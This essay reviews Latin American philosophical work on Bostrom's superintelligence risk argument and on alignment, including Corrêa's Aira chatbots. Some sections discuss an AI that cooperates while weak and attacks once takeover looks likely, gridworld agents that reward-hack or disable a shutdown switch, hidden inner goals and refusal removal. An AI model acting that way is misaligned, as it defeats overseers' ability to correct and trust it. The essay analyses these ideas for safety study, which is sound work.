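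A harsher charge comes from Chile, where Tillería Aqueveque (2022) writes in *Transhumanismo e Inteligencia Artificial* that Bostrom's programme is to complete the abandonment of the human species in favour of a new one. The passage about the galaxy is evidence against this, because in it humans and other animals survive and prosper, and becoming posthuman is an opportunity. Tillería Aqueveque relies instead on Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, quoting it on "fine-tuning", the puzzle of why the universe is so well suited to life, and on whether fine-tuning gives anyone a reason to believe in a designer. He takes this as a claim that the transhumanist project would be viable even if God had made the world. The quoted lines do not mention transhumanism or any project for changing people.

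Maureira-Velásquez, also in Chile, is more careful, distinguishing Bostrom from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who welcomes a coming fusion of people and machines. He also notes that Bostrom prefers not to use the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations. Duarte Arias calls Bostrom an optimist about the emergence of superintelligence, which conflates believing that superintelligence is likely with believing that it would be good, although he does mention that Bostrom worries about keeping it docile.

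### Consciousness, understanding and capability

People who doubt that machines could be superintelligent may be denying that machines can have consciousness, understanding or sufficient capability. Consciousness is having subjective experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing the color red. Understanding is grasping what words and symbols mean. Capability is being able to achieve results, such as proving a theorem, persuading a voter or breaking into a bank's computers. Bostrom defines superintelligence as a level of performance, so the risk argument depends on capability alone. An objection about consciousness or understanding counts against that argument only with the added premise that some dangerous kind of performance is impossible without consciousness or understanding.

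Duarte Arias fairly summarizes the Australian philosopher David Chalmers's argument that AI will come to exceed the most brilliant human, and that such an AI would lead to one that exceeds people by a wide margin. One of Chalmers's reasons for expecting machines to reach the human level is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who are intelligent and can plan, should be able to do it too.

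Tillería Aqueveque calls a close equivalence between AI and the human brain an "imposibilidad ontológica", meaning that the nature of the two things rules it out. He starts from a 2017 article that describes machine learning as a statistical technique running on silicon, very unlike a biological brain, and notes that science still knows too little about the brain to copy it. The article predicts that AI and brain science will converge later this century, which Tillería Aqueveque considers too generous. He argues that cognitive science cannot yet predict how facts relate to people's beliefs and attitudes, and that AI enthusiasts wrongly assume a machine will come to resemble a mind if it stores enough information.

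Neither reason supports the word "impossibility". Ignorance about the brain today does not show what engineers can never build, and enthusiasts can be mistaken without machines failing. More importantly, the conclusion is only about whether machines can be like brains, and a machine could outperform a brain without being much like one. Tillería Aqueveque seems to accept this. Later in the same article he gives 2045 as the date when machines will become more intelligent than people, and finds it easy to suppose that humanity's descendants will literally be machines or clones. He also thinks the robot Sophia would easily qualify as a person under the American bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt's definition, which requires self-reflection and rationality but not human birth. His main evidence of Sophia's creativity is a picture sold at auction, which the robot made with a human artist.

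### Searle, Penrose and Dreyfus in Colombia

Duarte Arias has a stronger case. He argues that superintelligence of the relevant kind requires AGI, and that three well-known arguments suggest AGI is out of reach.

The American philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker shut in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to send back fluent, intelligent answers, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand either. Many philosophers dispute this conclusion. The thought experiment assumes, however, that the system is capable of giving good answers. If the Chinese messages were orders to a stockbroker or an army, they would have the same effects whether or not anyone in the room understood them.

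The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose does deny that machines can do everything human mathematicians can. He supposes that a formal system F contains all the sound methods of mathematical reasoning available to people, and that a mathematician considers the possibility "I am F". If it is true, F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and for F′ one of these is the sentence G(F′). The mathematician can see that if "I am F" is true, G(F′) is true. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), although it was supposed to include every insight of this kind. Penrose concludes that the mathematician cannot be F, and that the same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

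The argument is weakest where it assumes that mathematicians can be certain their own methods are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false result. Real mathematicians make mistakes, and the argument would not apply to a machine that reasoned as well as they do, with occasional errors. Duarte Arias goes further than Penrose, suggesting that an AI reasoning about its own workings would fall into paradox. But Gödel's sentence does not produce a paradox; the system just fails to prove it. In places, Duarte Arias also limits the result to machines built on a symbolic model, which leaves open what other designs could do. Even if Penrose were right, a machine would not need to prove its own Gödel sentence to plan better than people.

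Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher whose phenomenology Corrêa and de Oliveira apply to alignment, attacked the AI research of the 1960s. In Duarte Arias's summary, Dreyfus thought that its practitioners made four mistakes:

- they treated the brain as a set of on-off switches;
- they took the mind to be a formal system;
- they believed that rules could capture all intelligent behaviour;
- they assumed that the world divides into independent facts.

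Human beings recognise patterns by drawing on a whole situation, and they solve open-ended problems by moving their bodies among things. Dreyfus concluded that machines without bodies would fail at such tasks. His conclusion bears on what machines can do, and for decades it was a good prediction about programs made of hand-written rules. The success of systems that instead learn patterns from enormous numbers of examples arguably confirms what Dreyfus wrote about rules, but it also removes much of the reason for extending his conclusion to machines in general.

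Duarte Arias himself makes a similar point, noting that the Wright brothers did not need to copy the flapping of birds' wings to fly. He suggests that designing AI independently of the brain may be more promising. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that certain features of biology, which nobody yet understands or can reproduce, stand in the way.

### When the ability belongs to the machine

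In the rest of his article, Duarte Arias considers whether AI can raise human beings to a higher evolutionary stage. He classifies cognitive enhancements as restorative, within human limits, or superhuman. Sincrolab, a set of therapeutic games that adapt to patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, restores impaired abilities. A chess player who trains with Google DeepMind's AlphaZero improves within human limits. A superhuman enhancement would require a radical change in the quality of a person's experience, and he finds no AI that causes such a change.

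To show why, he adapts a thought experiment by the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. Programmers give an AI every fact about colour, and someone then holds a red object in front of its camera. The AI can describe what happens in a person's brain when they see red, explain what the colour means in different cultures and predict how someone will react to it, but it cannot say what seeing red feels like. Its information about infrared light would not let a person experience infrared either.

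These points about consciousness may be true, but the machine in the example can still predict people's reactions, which is what it would need to manipulate them. Duarte Arias also argues that when a machine processes information better than people can, the processing belongs to the machine, so human beings have not been enhanced. That is a reasonable objection to a transhumanist who expects AI to transform humanity from within. It doesn't affect the risk argument, which already assumes that the superior ability belongs to the machine.

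Duarte Arias does make one claim about capability, that existing systems exceed people only in the tasks their developers built them for. He lists ChatGPT alongside AlphaZero and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. That comparison was already strained when the journal accepted the article in November 2024, and he himself describes ChatGPT as a study companion, a colleague at work and a teacher.

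### Calculation without feeling

Maureira-Velásquez objects that Bostrom describes superintelligence in terms that are too human, though he does not argue that it is impossible. He begins with Heidegger's view that modern technology "challenges" nature to deliver energy and information, and that cybernetics is the corresponding form of thought, which represents and calculates. Maureira-Velásquez equates intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense with this calculating thought. On his reading, the supposedly inhuman machine is one human faculty, greatly amplified, and Bostrom's main concern remains the survival of human beings and their values.

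Maureira-Velásquez argues that Bostrom and Kurzweil leave out feeling, as well as the capacity to err and wander that Michel Foucault considered basic to life. He notes that the Spanish verb "contar" means both to count and to tell a story, and writes that they keep only the first meaning.

This describes Bostrom's definition accurately, but Bostrom deliberately kept the definition narrow so that it would cover machines with no inner life. A machine without feeling could still plan effectively, and its lack of feeling is hardly reassuring. Only one part of the objection might bear on what machines can do. Maureira-Velásquez quotes the American writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that science, art and innovation are inherently inefficient because they depend on trying things that fail, and that efficiency should be left to robots. Machines would make poor scientists if they could not make many failed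 attempts, but programs such as AlphaZero learn by making enormous numbers of bad moves against themselves, and a computer can usually make more failed attempts than a person can.

Maureira-Velásquez also criticises Bostrom for preferring a single superintelligent global authority to many competing machines, and compares that authority to a Leviathan. The worry is serious, since a mistake in the authority's values might be impossible to undo. But it concerns Bostrom's remedy and gives no reason to think that the danger from superintelligence is smaller.

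### Artificial life and fast minds

Maldonado (2025) argues in *Un motivo de optimismo con respecto a la inteligencia artificial* that AI is truly intelligent and also alive. Maldonado, who works in the medical faculty of a university in Bogotá, draws on artificial life, a research programme that the American computer scientist Christopher Langton launched in the 1980s. He argues that no definition of life works, so it is better to look at what living things do. He describes metabolism as turning one thing into another, which in computational terms is processing information. Living things also reproduce, and he points out that programs now write other programs.

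This criterion for life is too broad, since a pocket calculator turns one thing into another when it adds two numbers. Maldonado also writes that AI recognises itself as a sentient being, and cites an article about a Google engineer who believed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. But a program trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I am sentient" whether or not it is true.

His view of the consequences does not depend on any of this. He sees AI as the next step in evolution, calls it "esencialmente incontrolable" (essentially uncontrollable), and expects it to overtake people who go on thinking and living "algorithmically", that is, by fixed procedures. Humans' advantage lies in intuition, imagination, improvisation and free play, which he believes Western civilisation has suppressed for centuries. He also wants everyone to learn to read and write code, and compares those who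 reject AI to the Luddites. He dismisses transhumanism as a silly intellectual fashion.

Maldonado thus accepts two of the most alarming claims in the debate, that machines may surpass people and that nobody can control them, but remains optimistic, mainly because he thinks human beings were never the summit of evolution. But a species that is surpassed has no guarantee of survival, as Rico Moreno's example of the Neanderthals illustrates. The human advantage is also less secure than Maldonado suggests, because he recommends creativity as the way to stay ahead of generative AI a few pages after crediting it with creating new ideas, images and worlds. He also contradicts himself about control, since he calls AI uncontrollable but concludes that the fundamental problem is who controls technology and for what purpose.

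*Uma nova abordagem para a Ética da IA*, an article from Brasília by Silva and Nadaletti published in October 2025, discusses what consciousness might mean for the machines themselves. It takes up Bostrom and Yudkowsky's idea of the subjective rate of time. The faster a mind processes information, the more slowly the outside world seems to move. If an AI can suffer and runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, one calendar year of suffering could feel like 1,000 years to it.

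The ethical argument depends entirely on the second "if", which Silva and Nadaletti openly state as a premise. Their example is useful because it clearly separates consciousness from capability, since the machine would be just as fast if it could not suffer. Quaresma quotes Bostrom's estimate that a digital copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a day. People trying to supervise such a machine would face the same difficulty whether or not it experienced those thousand years.

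### Capability in late 2026

The most recent of these discussions is Asplanato's *La Singularidad en Inteligencia Artificial* (June 2026), a paper meant to inform policy debate at CILAC, an open science forum for Latin America and the Caribbean. Asplanato divides AI into three levels: narrow AI, which exists; AGI, of which he says there is no verified example; and superintelligence, which he places in "la especulación filosófica". His timeline, which he describes as illustrative, puts early AGI in 2027–2030, an AGI that can redesign its own algorithms under human supervision in 2030–2035, and superintelligence in 2035–2040.

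He is right that superintelligence does not exist. AI systems in late 2026 still fail at some things that people find easy, and none greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. But superintelligence looks closer than most of these works imply. General-purpose models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

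Penrose's argument concerns what a formal system can prove in principle, so these results do not refute it, but they do show that it is no guide to whether machines can match mathematicians in practice. They are stronger evidence against the claim that AI succeeds only at the task its developers built it for, since the same model may write software, work on a proof and draft a contract. They also count against Dreyfus's expectation that machines without bodies could not handle open-ended problems, at least for problems that people can set out in words, symbols or code. Something like the self-improvement on Asplanato's timeline has begun several years before the period he gives for it, since AI now contributes to AI research, though people still direct much of the work.

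Asplanato handles consciousness better than most. He separates a "functional singularity", the rapid growth of technical capabilities, from a "strong ontological singularity", in which a machine would become a person. He then shows that whether a machine could become a person depends on the philosophy one starts from. A functionalist, who defines a mind by what it does, can say yes in principle. So can a supporter of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system unifies its information. A follower of Thomas Aquinas must say no, because an artefact has no rational soul. Asplanato argues that governments need not wait for philosophers to agree before regulating the capabilities that already exist.

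His division nevertheless leaves out the danger that Bostrom described. Following Vinge, he first defines the singularity as growth that becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. He then splits it into a functional half, which includes the growth but not the loss of control, and an ontological half, which concerns personhood. He mentions the fear of losing control of autonomous systems only in his introduction, where he presents it as an extreme position that distracts from present problems. A highly capable system that resisted correction but was not a person would fit neither half.

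## Orthogonality and value alignment in Brazilian philosophy

Corrêa and de Oliveira worry about a very capable system that resists correction, whether or not it is a person. They wrote their 2020 article at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre, where de Oliveira was a professor and Corrêa, who had a master's degree in electrical engineering, was a doctoral student in philosophy. The article is an unusually clear case of adopting the risk arguments, because they accept Bostrom's premises. They turn to phenomenology for a way to solve the alignment problem, whereas other philosophers used it to dismiss the whole subject.

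### When an AI would turn on people

Corrêa and de Oliveira borrow a condition from the researcher Carl Shulman for when an AI would stop cooperating with humanity and attack. P is the probability, in the AI's own estimate, that an attack would succeed. EU stands for expected utility, which measures how much of what it values the AI expects to get. A rational AI attacks only if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation)

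Suppose that, in their inequality, success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 40. The left side is then 100 × P, so the AI attacks if P is above 0.4. If people would punish a failed attack, so that failure is worth −100, P has to be above 0.7. If failure is worth 0 again but people make cooperation worth 80, P has to be above 0.8.

An AI with the first set of values would cooperate for as long as it was weak. It does better by working with people when P is 0.1, but with the same goals it attacks when P is 0.5. People could therefore learn little about its goals from years of good behaviour, unless it had already passed up a real chance to take over.

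But the inequality doesn't show that an AI will attack. If taking over were worth only 30 to the AI, because it cared about the people it would have to disempower, it would prefer cooperation even if success were certain. This example puts numbers on Thorstad's point about robbing banks. The risk argument still needs a reason to expect that a capable AI would value a takeover much more than cooperation.

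### Orthogonality and Hume

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligent system will not necessarily have good values. Corrêa and de Oliveira call the thinking behind it analogous to "Hume's guillotine". David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Philosophers usually take him to mean that facts alone cannot establish what people ought to do. Corrêa and de Oliveira infer that reason and morality are to some extent independent, as Bostrom thinks intelligence and values are.

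Orthogonality is similar in spirit to Hume's claim, but a philosopher can accept either one and reject the other, because orthogonality concerns which agents are possible and Hume's claim concerns which statements follow from which.

A philosopher can agree with Hume that nobody can deduce moral truths from facts and still reject orthogonality. She might think that any sufficiently intelligent mind sees moral truths directly, much as it sees that two and two make four, and that anyone who sees them must be motivated by them. On that view, a superintelligent torturer is impossible.

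Her colleague thinks that "wrong" means "causing needless suffering", so for him facts about suffering entail moral conclusions. He can still accept orthogonality, because a superintelligence might deduce that torture is wrong and torture people anyway if it had no desire to avoid doing wrong.

They disagree about whether knowing what is right makes an agent want to do it. In an earlier part of the same book, Hume also held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. This view is much closer to orthogonality than the passage Corrêa and de Oliveira quote. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that orthogonality could be true even if Hume's theory of motivation is false, for instance because a strong enough desire might override an agent's moral beliefs.

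Corrêa and de Oliveira also give "Hume's fork" as another English name for the guillotine, but the fork is a different doctrine. It divides the objects of human inquiry into relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, and matters of fact. This mistake affects their explanation, because they class factual statements as matters of fact and statements about what ought to be as relations of ideas. Just before the passage they quote, Hume argues that morality consists neither in relations that reason could demonstrate nor in any fact that the understanding could discover.

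De Oliveira and Corrêa dropped the wrong name in their later work but made the analogy stronger. In 2020 they gave Bostrom's definition first and the comparison second. In *Singularity and Coordination Problems* (2023), they define the orthogonality thesis as the claim that factual analysis cannot yield ethical conclusions, and they infer from it that intelligence and goals can be freely combined. That doesn't follow, as the first philosopher's position shows. The definition also gives critics an easy but mistaken refutation, since anyone who thinks facts can support moral conclusions will believe the risk argument has lost its second premise.

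*Dynamic Normativity*, Corrêa's doctoral thesis (2024), keeps the comparison with Hume but adds a better illustration. Two people walk through the same maze, one looking for the exit and the other wanting to see every dead end. They could be equally good at finding their way, and nobody could tell from their skill what either was trying to do.

### How a goal goes wrong

If intelligence doesn't give an AI good values, its designers have to provide them. Corrêa and de Oliveira focus on specification errors, in which an agent learns perfectly from clear data but does harm because programmers misstated its goal.

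In his thesis, Corrêa illustrates harmful side effects and reward hacking with agents that move around small grids. One agent earns a reward for reaching a green square and loses some for every step away from it. The reward doesn't account for a vase in the way, so the agent's best route goes through the vase, causing a harmful side effect. Another agent's designer wants it to run laps, so it earns a reward each time it crosses a checkpoint clockwise. It can earn as much by stepping back and forth across one checkpoint, which is reward hacking.

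A third grid illustrates Bostrom's reasoning about shutdown on a very small scale. Before reaching its goal, the agent has to pass a switch that has a 50 percent chance of ending the run. A button off the direct route disables the switch. If reaching the goal earns 10 points and taking the detour loses 3, the agent gets 7 points by disabling the switch first, but only 5 on average by taking the direct route.

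Corrêa and de Oliveira think it is a mistake to compare an agent that tampers with its own reward signal to a drug user. Human appetites can be satisfied, but an agent built to maximise its reward would never have enough, and would look for ways to stop anyone from interfering. People are the most likely to interfere, so a fault that sounds harmless could lead to the danger in Bostrom's argument.

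### Why they doubt that machines can learn values

Corrêa and de Oliveira then ask whether the two main traditions of AI could avoid such errors. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them with if-then rules. They object that it ignores time, although human cognition operates on a timescale of about ten milliseconds. It also treats the mind as a box that receives input from the body, computes a plan and sends back commands, which leaves out reflexes. They also take from Dreyfus the objection that the world is infinitely complex, so a finite creature cannot hold a copy of it. This last point applies well to values, because no list of rules could cover every case like that of the vase.

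Connectionist AI uses artificial neural networks, which learn from examples. A network can learn the wrong rule if more than one rule fits its examples. Corrêa and de Oliveira retell a story about a network that learned to spot military vehicles hidden among trees and then failed on new photographs. The pictures with vehicles had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect brightness. The story may be a legend, since it circulates in several versions without a documented experiment, but real networks do fail in this way. A system that learned values from examples of good conduct might likewise learn something that merely accompanied good conduct in those examples.

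They find a problem with each of the more sophisticated methods too:

- Designers could write down a person's values as a utility function, but the theory behind such functions requires consistent preferences, and experiments show that people don't have them.
- A machine could watch a person and infer what that person values, but it might mistake human errors and vices for goals.
- A machine could try to serve a person's goals while remaining uncertain what they are, but it would still have to interpret ambiguous behaviour and coordinate with the person.
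- People could reward the machine themselves, but it might learn to manipulate them.

These objections are sound, and AI safety researchers had already raised most of them. But they mostly concern a machine's incentives once it is working and the evidence it gets about human values, so they do not show that neural networks are the wrong kind of system. A machine that depended on people for its reward would have a reason to manipulate them whether its designers had used rules, neural networks or something else.

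### A body in the world

Corrêa and de Oliveira draw their alternative from Heidegger by way of Dreyfus. Heidegger described human existence as being-in-the-world, meaning that people are involved with things before they theorize about them. A carpenter, for example, normally uses a hammer without consulting a mental description of it. Dreyfus argued that manipulating symbols could never produce this involvement.

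The American cognitive scientist Randall Beer developed related ideas into a research framework called situated, embodied dynamics. "Situated" means that acting in an environment is more basic than describing it, and that the environment gives an action its meaning. "Embodied" means that the shape and mechanics of the body help produce behaviour. "Dynamics" refers to the mathematics of change, which describes a system using a set of possible states S, an ordered set of times T, and a rule φ that takes the system from one state to the next. Brain, body and environment continually alter one another, so behaviour is a property of all three together.

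Presumably a machine of this kind would learn that vases matter by living among people who own them. But Corrêa and de Oliveira don't describe a training method or report an experiment, and they end by calling for better education in dynamical systems. They also accept that people often use mental representations and that a complete theory of cognition would probably draw on all three approaches.

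Their mathematics allows S to consist of symbols and T to consist of whole numbers, so an ordinary chess program counts as a dynamical system. Any difference must therefore come from the body and its surroundings. Yet "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper from which they took their specification errors, uses a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot has a body and works in a room, but it may still knock over a vase or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it.

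The orthogonality thesis, which Corrêa and de Oliveira accept, raises a more serious objection. If living among people gave a machine a full understanding of what they value, it would become better at predicting people and planning around them, whatever its goals were. Con artists have human bodies and share the human world, and they understand their victims very well. To solve the alignment problem, embodiment would have to change the machine's goals, and Corrêa and de Oliveira do not explain how it could.

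### One third of what?

To show that experts are worried, Corrêa and de Oliveira cite a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, but they seem to present an average probability as a share of respondents. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent to divide 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The two worst outcomes together received an average of about one third. Corrêa and de Oliveira report instead that 33 percent of the respondents classified the arrival of human-level machine intelligence as "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

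These are very different findings. The average probability of a bad outcome would have been one third if every expert had given it one third, or if a third of them had been certain of disaster and the rest certain that all would be well. In the first case, nobody would have classified the development as bad.

De Oliveira and Corrêa repeat the figure in 2023, adding that there were 170 respondents. Corrêa omits it from his thesis, but he appears to make the same mistake with a later survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. He writes that 10 percent of its respondents had a negative outlook and 5 percent an extremely negative one. These figures, too, were probabilities, which the median respondent gave to a bad and an extremely bad outcome. In this case the error weakens Corrêa's own argument, because a reader could more easily dismiss an extremely pessimistic 5 percent of researchers as a fringe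 than a typical researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of something as bad as human extinction.

### The pandemic as a warning

In the 2023 paper, published in a history journal at the University of São Paulo, de Oliveira and Corrêa shift their focus from the machine to the society that builds it. In their model, an AI could cause a catastrophe only if it gained a decisive advantage over people, for instance through cyberattacks on power grids, and several safeguards failed, including its confinement and the alignment of its goals. They think a slow takeoff is more likely than a sudden one, but not necessarily easier to manage. They still describe a fast takeoff as a drastic takeover in this paper, which is in English, so translation was not the only cause of that confusion in their Portuguese article.

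De Oliveira and Corrêa take their evidence about society from COVID-19. Following the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, they identify three failures of coordination. Governments did not learn from earlier outbreaks, such as SARS, which appeared in 2002 and killed 774 people. They responded poorly to warnings, although experts had expected another dangerous coronavirus for two decades and masks and test kits were cheap to store. They also took too long to agree that there was a serious problem. De Oliveira and Corrêa ask how governments that neglected a recognised danger would deal with one whose existence experts still dispute.

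They find little sign that developers would make up for this. In a 2017 survey of 45 projects to build AGI, 13 had active or moderate involvement in safety work, two dismissed the need for it and 30 did not specify any involvement. Some of those 30 may be working on safety without publishing anything about it, which weakens the evidence.

The pandemic is good evidence about institutions, but it does not show that advanced AI would be dangerous. The pandemic response also had successes that the argument leaves out, such as the development of effective vaccines within a year. AI could be harder to deal with than a virus in one respect, because unlike a virus, it could plan around the people trying to stop it.

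De Oliveira and Corrêa conclude that poor coordination "may well be our only and true existential risks". The word "only" is too strong. Coordination could give developers time by letting them all slow down, but they would still have to work out how to align a machine. Even a fully coordinated world could agree to switch on a system that everyone wrongly believed was safe.

### The conditions in *Dynamic Normativity*

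Corrêa returned to the machine in his thesis, written in English, by which time he had become more sceptical about some of the risk argument. He considers it unwise to base a research programme on an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might take far more effort than the last. He prefers to start from the failures of existing systems, which require no speculation.

He proposes four necessary conditions for alignment:

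1. Goals are fundamental to intelligent and intentional behaviour.
2. Intentions run through human behaviour.
3. Preferences about what ought to be done run through human intentions.
4. By acting, people leave traces of their preferences in their environment.

If these conditions hold, a machine that models people and their surroundings accurately can learn something about their values. Someone who watches a man carry boxes soon works out what he is trying to do. Corrêa's maze example suggests that this is not always so easy, because an observer may have to ask the two walkers what they want. He therefore recommends adding people's stated preferences to what a machine can observe.

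The three conditions that Corrêa calls sufficient for alignment are that a system should combine different people's preferences coherently, include those preferences in the objective it learns from, and have safeguards against harmful side effects. But his central claim is that alignment will fail if a system does not meet these conditions, which makes them necessary rather than sufficient. Elsewhere, he more accurately describes them as establishing a minimum level of alignment.

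The three conditions could not guarantee alignment because Corrêa limits most of the thesis to outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure the trained system adopts that objective. A system could meet all three conditions during training and still have a different goal and reasons to hide it. This case matters most for catastrophic risk, and it corresponds to the AI in Shulman's inequality that cooperates while P is low.

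The first of the three conditions is also harder to meet than it sounds. In one of Corrêa's examples, people rank four answers that a chatbot could give when a user asks what to call it:

| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 33% | A, B, C, D |
| 13% | D, A, B, C |
| 25% | D, A, C, B |
| 29% | B, C, D, A |

If only first choices count, D wins with 38 percent. The Borda count, one of the methods Corrêa discusses, gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. For every hundred people, A gets 175 points, B 166, D 143 and C 116, so A wins. If the answers are compared in pairs, none wins, because majorities prefer A to B, B to D, and D to A. Corrêa accepts that every voting rule has defects and suggests that designers may need to combine several. His condition requires designers to be coherent, but they still have to choose a rule, and that choice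 can determine which values the machine learns.

### What he built and measured

Unlike most philosophers who write about alignment, Corrêa also tried to align language models himself. He further trained existing models to be helpful, harmless and honest, producing Aira, a family of small chatbots in English and Portuguese. The largest had 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

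He first trained them on tens of thousands of sample conversations in which an assistant answered questions or politely refused. He then trained the smallest English model on pairs of answers, so that it became more likely to give the better answer in each pair. Finally, he built separate models that detected toxic text and could block a bad answer before the user saw it. He published the models, data and code.

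The tests covered school science questions (ARC), toxic statements about minority groups (ToxiGen) and common falsehoods (TruthfulQA). Higher scores are better on all three.

| English model | ARC | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, before training | 21.84 | 43.62 | 40.67 |
| Aira-124M, after sample conversations | 24.57 | 48.62 | 41.02 |
| Aira-124M, after paired answers as well | 24.66 | 54.79 | 42.61 |
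| GPT-2 XL, before training | 30.29 | 41.70 | 38.54 |
| Aira-1B5, after sample conversations | 28.92 | 56.60 | 41.16 |

All eight English models that Corrêa trained on conversations improved on the toxicity test, and seven improved on truthfulness. The three with more than a billion parameters got worse at science questions, which Corrêa interprets as a tradeoff of alignment. But the science scores are hard to interpret, because several models did no better than guessing, which would score about 25 percent since most questions have four possible answers.

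The toxicity detector was about 92 percent accurate on two English test sets, but only 70 and 74 percent on two Portuguese ones. For Portuguese, Corrêa had fewer training examples and a weaker model to start from. His model for predicting which of two English answers people would prefer was right 55 percent of the time on an outside test, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

These experiments only partly test the conditions. Corrêa could not afford to pay people to write or rank answers, so he collected most of the conversations from existing chatbots, including OpenAI's, and used another project's model to rank the pairs of answers. Aira therefore learned human preferences indirectly, through other models. Corrêa treated the first condition only in theory because he had no rankings from people to combine. A chatbot of this size also has no realistic chance of taking over anything,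 so its good behaviour is no evidence of how a system that had such a chance would behave.

Corrêa doubts that his models understand politeness and thinks they have probably learned surface patterns that go with it. He writes that such training can at best produce "uncaring obedience" and at worst imitation that hides unknown objectives. The training is also easy to reverse, since anyone who swaps the good and bad answers in his data can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

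### Embodiment after language models

The thesis drops almost all discussion of the body. Corrêa still calls his position dynamic, but he explains that what matters for his purposes is remembering the environment. By this he mostly means people's social surroundings, such as laws and customs, which a machine can learn about from text. Aira consists of neural networks trained on examples and comparisons, using methods much like those he and de Oliveira judged unsuitable in 2020. Two of the objections that Corrêa lists against his own foundations come from Dreyfus, who had inspired their remedy.

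The progress of language models explains much of this change. In 2020, Corrêa and de Oliveira thought a machine might need a design very close to a human's to understand human concepts. Four years later, Corrêa could assume that a model trained on text has the concept of a vase. By late 2026, systems without bodies can explain why an owner would be upset about a broken vase and plan a task to avoid breaking it. These systems may well depend on the experience of the people with bodies who wrote the text, as a defender of embodiment can reply, but that means they do not need bodies of their own.

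Their other suspicion, that training on examples and rewards would not reliably give a machine human values, has held up much better. Users still get around trained models' safeguards, and Corrêa cites research in which suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity removed its refusals. But these models generally understand the request and know why they should refuse it. They lack a stable disposition to act on that knowledge, and the 2020 article gives no reason to think a body would provide one.

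Corrêa's later work is more practical. His *Curriculum vitae* lists doctorates from PUCRS and the University of Bonn in 2024, and a research post at Bonn since February of that year, where he works on methods for certifying that AI systems are trustworthy. He also helps lead Polyglot, a project to build language models for languages with little training data, and has given a talk on GigaVerbo, a very large collection of Portuguese text for training AI. Both projects address the shortage of training data that had limited his Portuguese models. De Oliveira, by contrast, published his decolonial critique of AI the same year Corrêa finished his thesis.

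## Whose values: alignment in decolonial and Amerindian thought

In his thesis, Corrêa asked how a machine could learn people's preferences and combine them. De Oliveira begins with the earlier questions of which people count and where their preferences came from. In his decolonial critique of AI, he still keeps part of the risk argument, quoting without objection Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence need not share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and humility.

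He has good reason to agree, although he doesn't state it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine's values depend on what its makers put in, deliberately or by accident, so anyone who accepts the thesis should care who the makers are and whom they listen to.

### Moral alignment

De Oliveira does not set out his argument in order, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. To align AI with moral values, people need to know what makes a value moral.
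2. Nobody can explain moral values without social norms, the customary rules that each person expects others to follow.
3. Norms in Latin America still carry hierarchies from colonial times.
4. A system that learned those norms would learn the hierarchies too.
5. So value alignment has to become "moral alignment", which is a political task as well as a technical one. It requires democratic inclusion across class, gender and race, and concern for the environment.

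He leaves the fourth step unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

The third premise relies on a distinction between colonialism and coloniality. Colonialism is rule by a foreign power, and it ended when the colonies became independent states. Coloniality, a concept from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, is the ranking of peoples and their knowledge that outlasted foreign rule. De Oliveira calls claims against colonialism "postcolonial" and claims against coloniality "decolonial". Brazil, for example, became independent in 1822 but kept slavery until 1888. Today, he reports, more than 52 million Brazilians live in poverty, and over 72 percent of them are black or brown, compared with a little over half of the whole population.

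The second premise is about how people come to hold moral values, not which values are right. If a society's norms determined which values are right, a racist norm would be right in a racist society, and de Oliveira would have no grounds for criticising it. He therefore uses equality as his standard. He justifies moral judgments through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until they fit together. The result depends on whose judgments are included, so in his argument democratic inclusion is both morally required and necessary for finding out what else is morally required.

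De Oliveira's commitment to equality seems to conflict with one of his sources, the Argentine theorist Walter Mignolo, who does not want decolonial thinkers to propose new universal principles. Equality across class, gender and race looks very much like such a principle. De Oliveira is closer to the American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine. She recommends starting with the people who are worst off, because the remedies they need would also help those with a single disadvantage. A designer could follow this advice by testing a system first on the people most likely to suffer from its mistakes. According to research de Oliveira cites, the people with the most control over a system's fairness are currently those it affects least.

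De Oliveira wants to limit alignment to moral values, which leaves out everyday preferences such as keeping a vase intact. He also writes that Bostrom speculated about an "ultimate value", apparently because he translated Bostrom's "final" values back into English from Portuguese. The phrase suggests the highest good, but Bostrom's final values can be trivial.

### "What about present humanity?"

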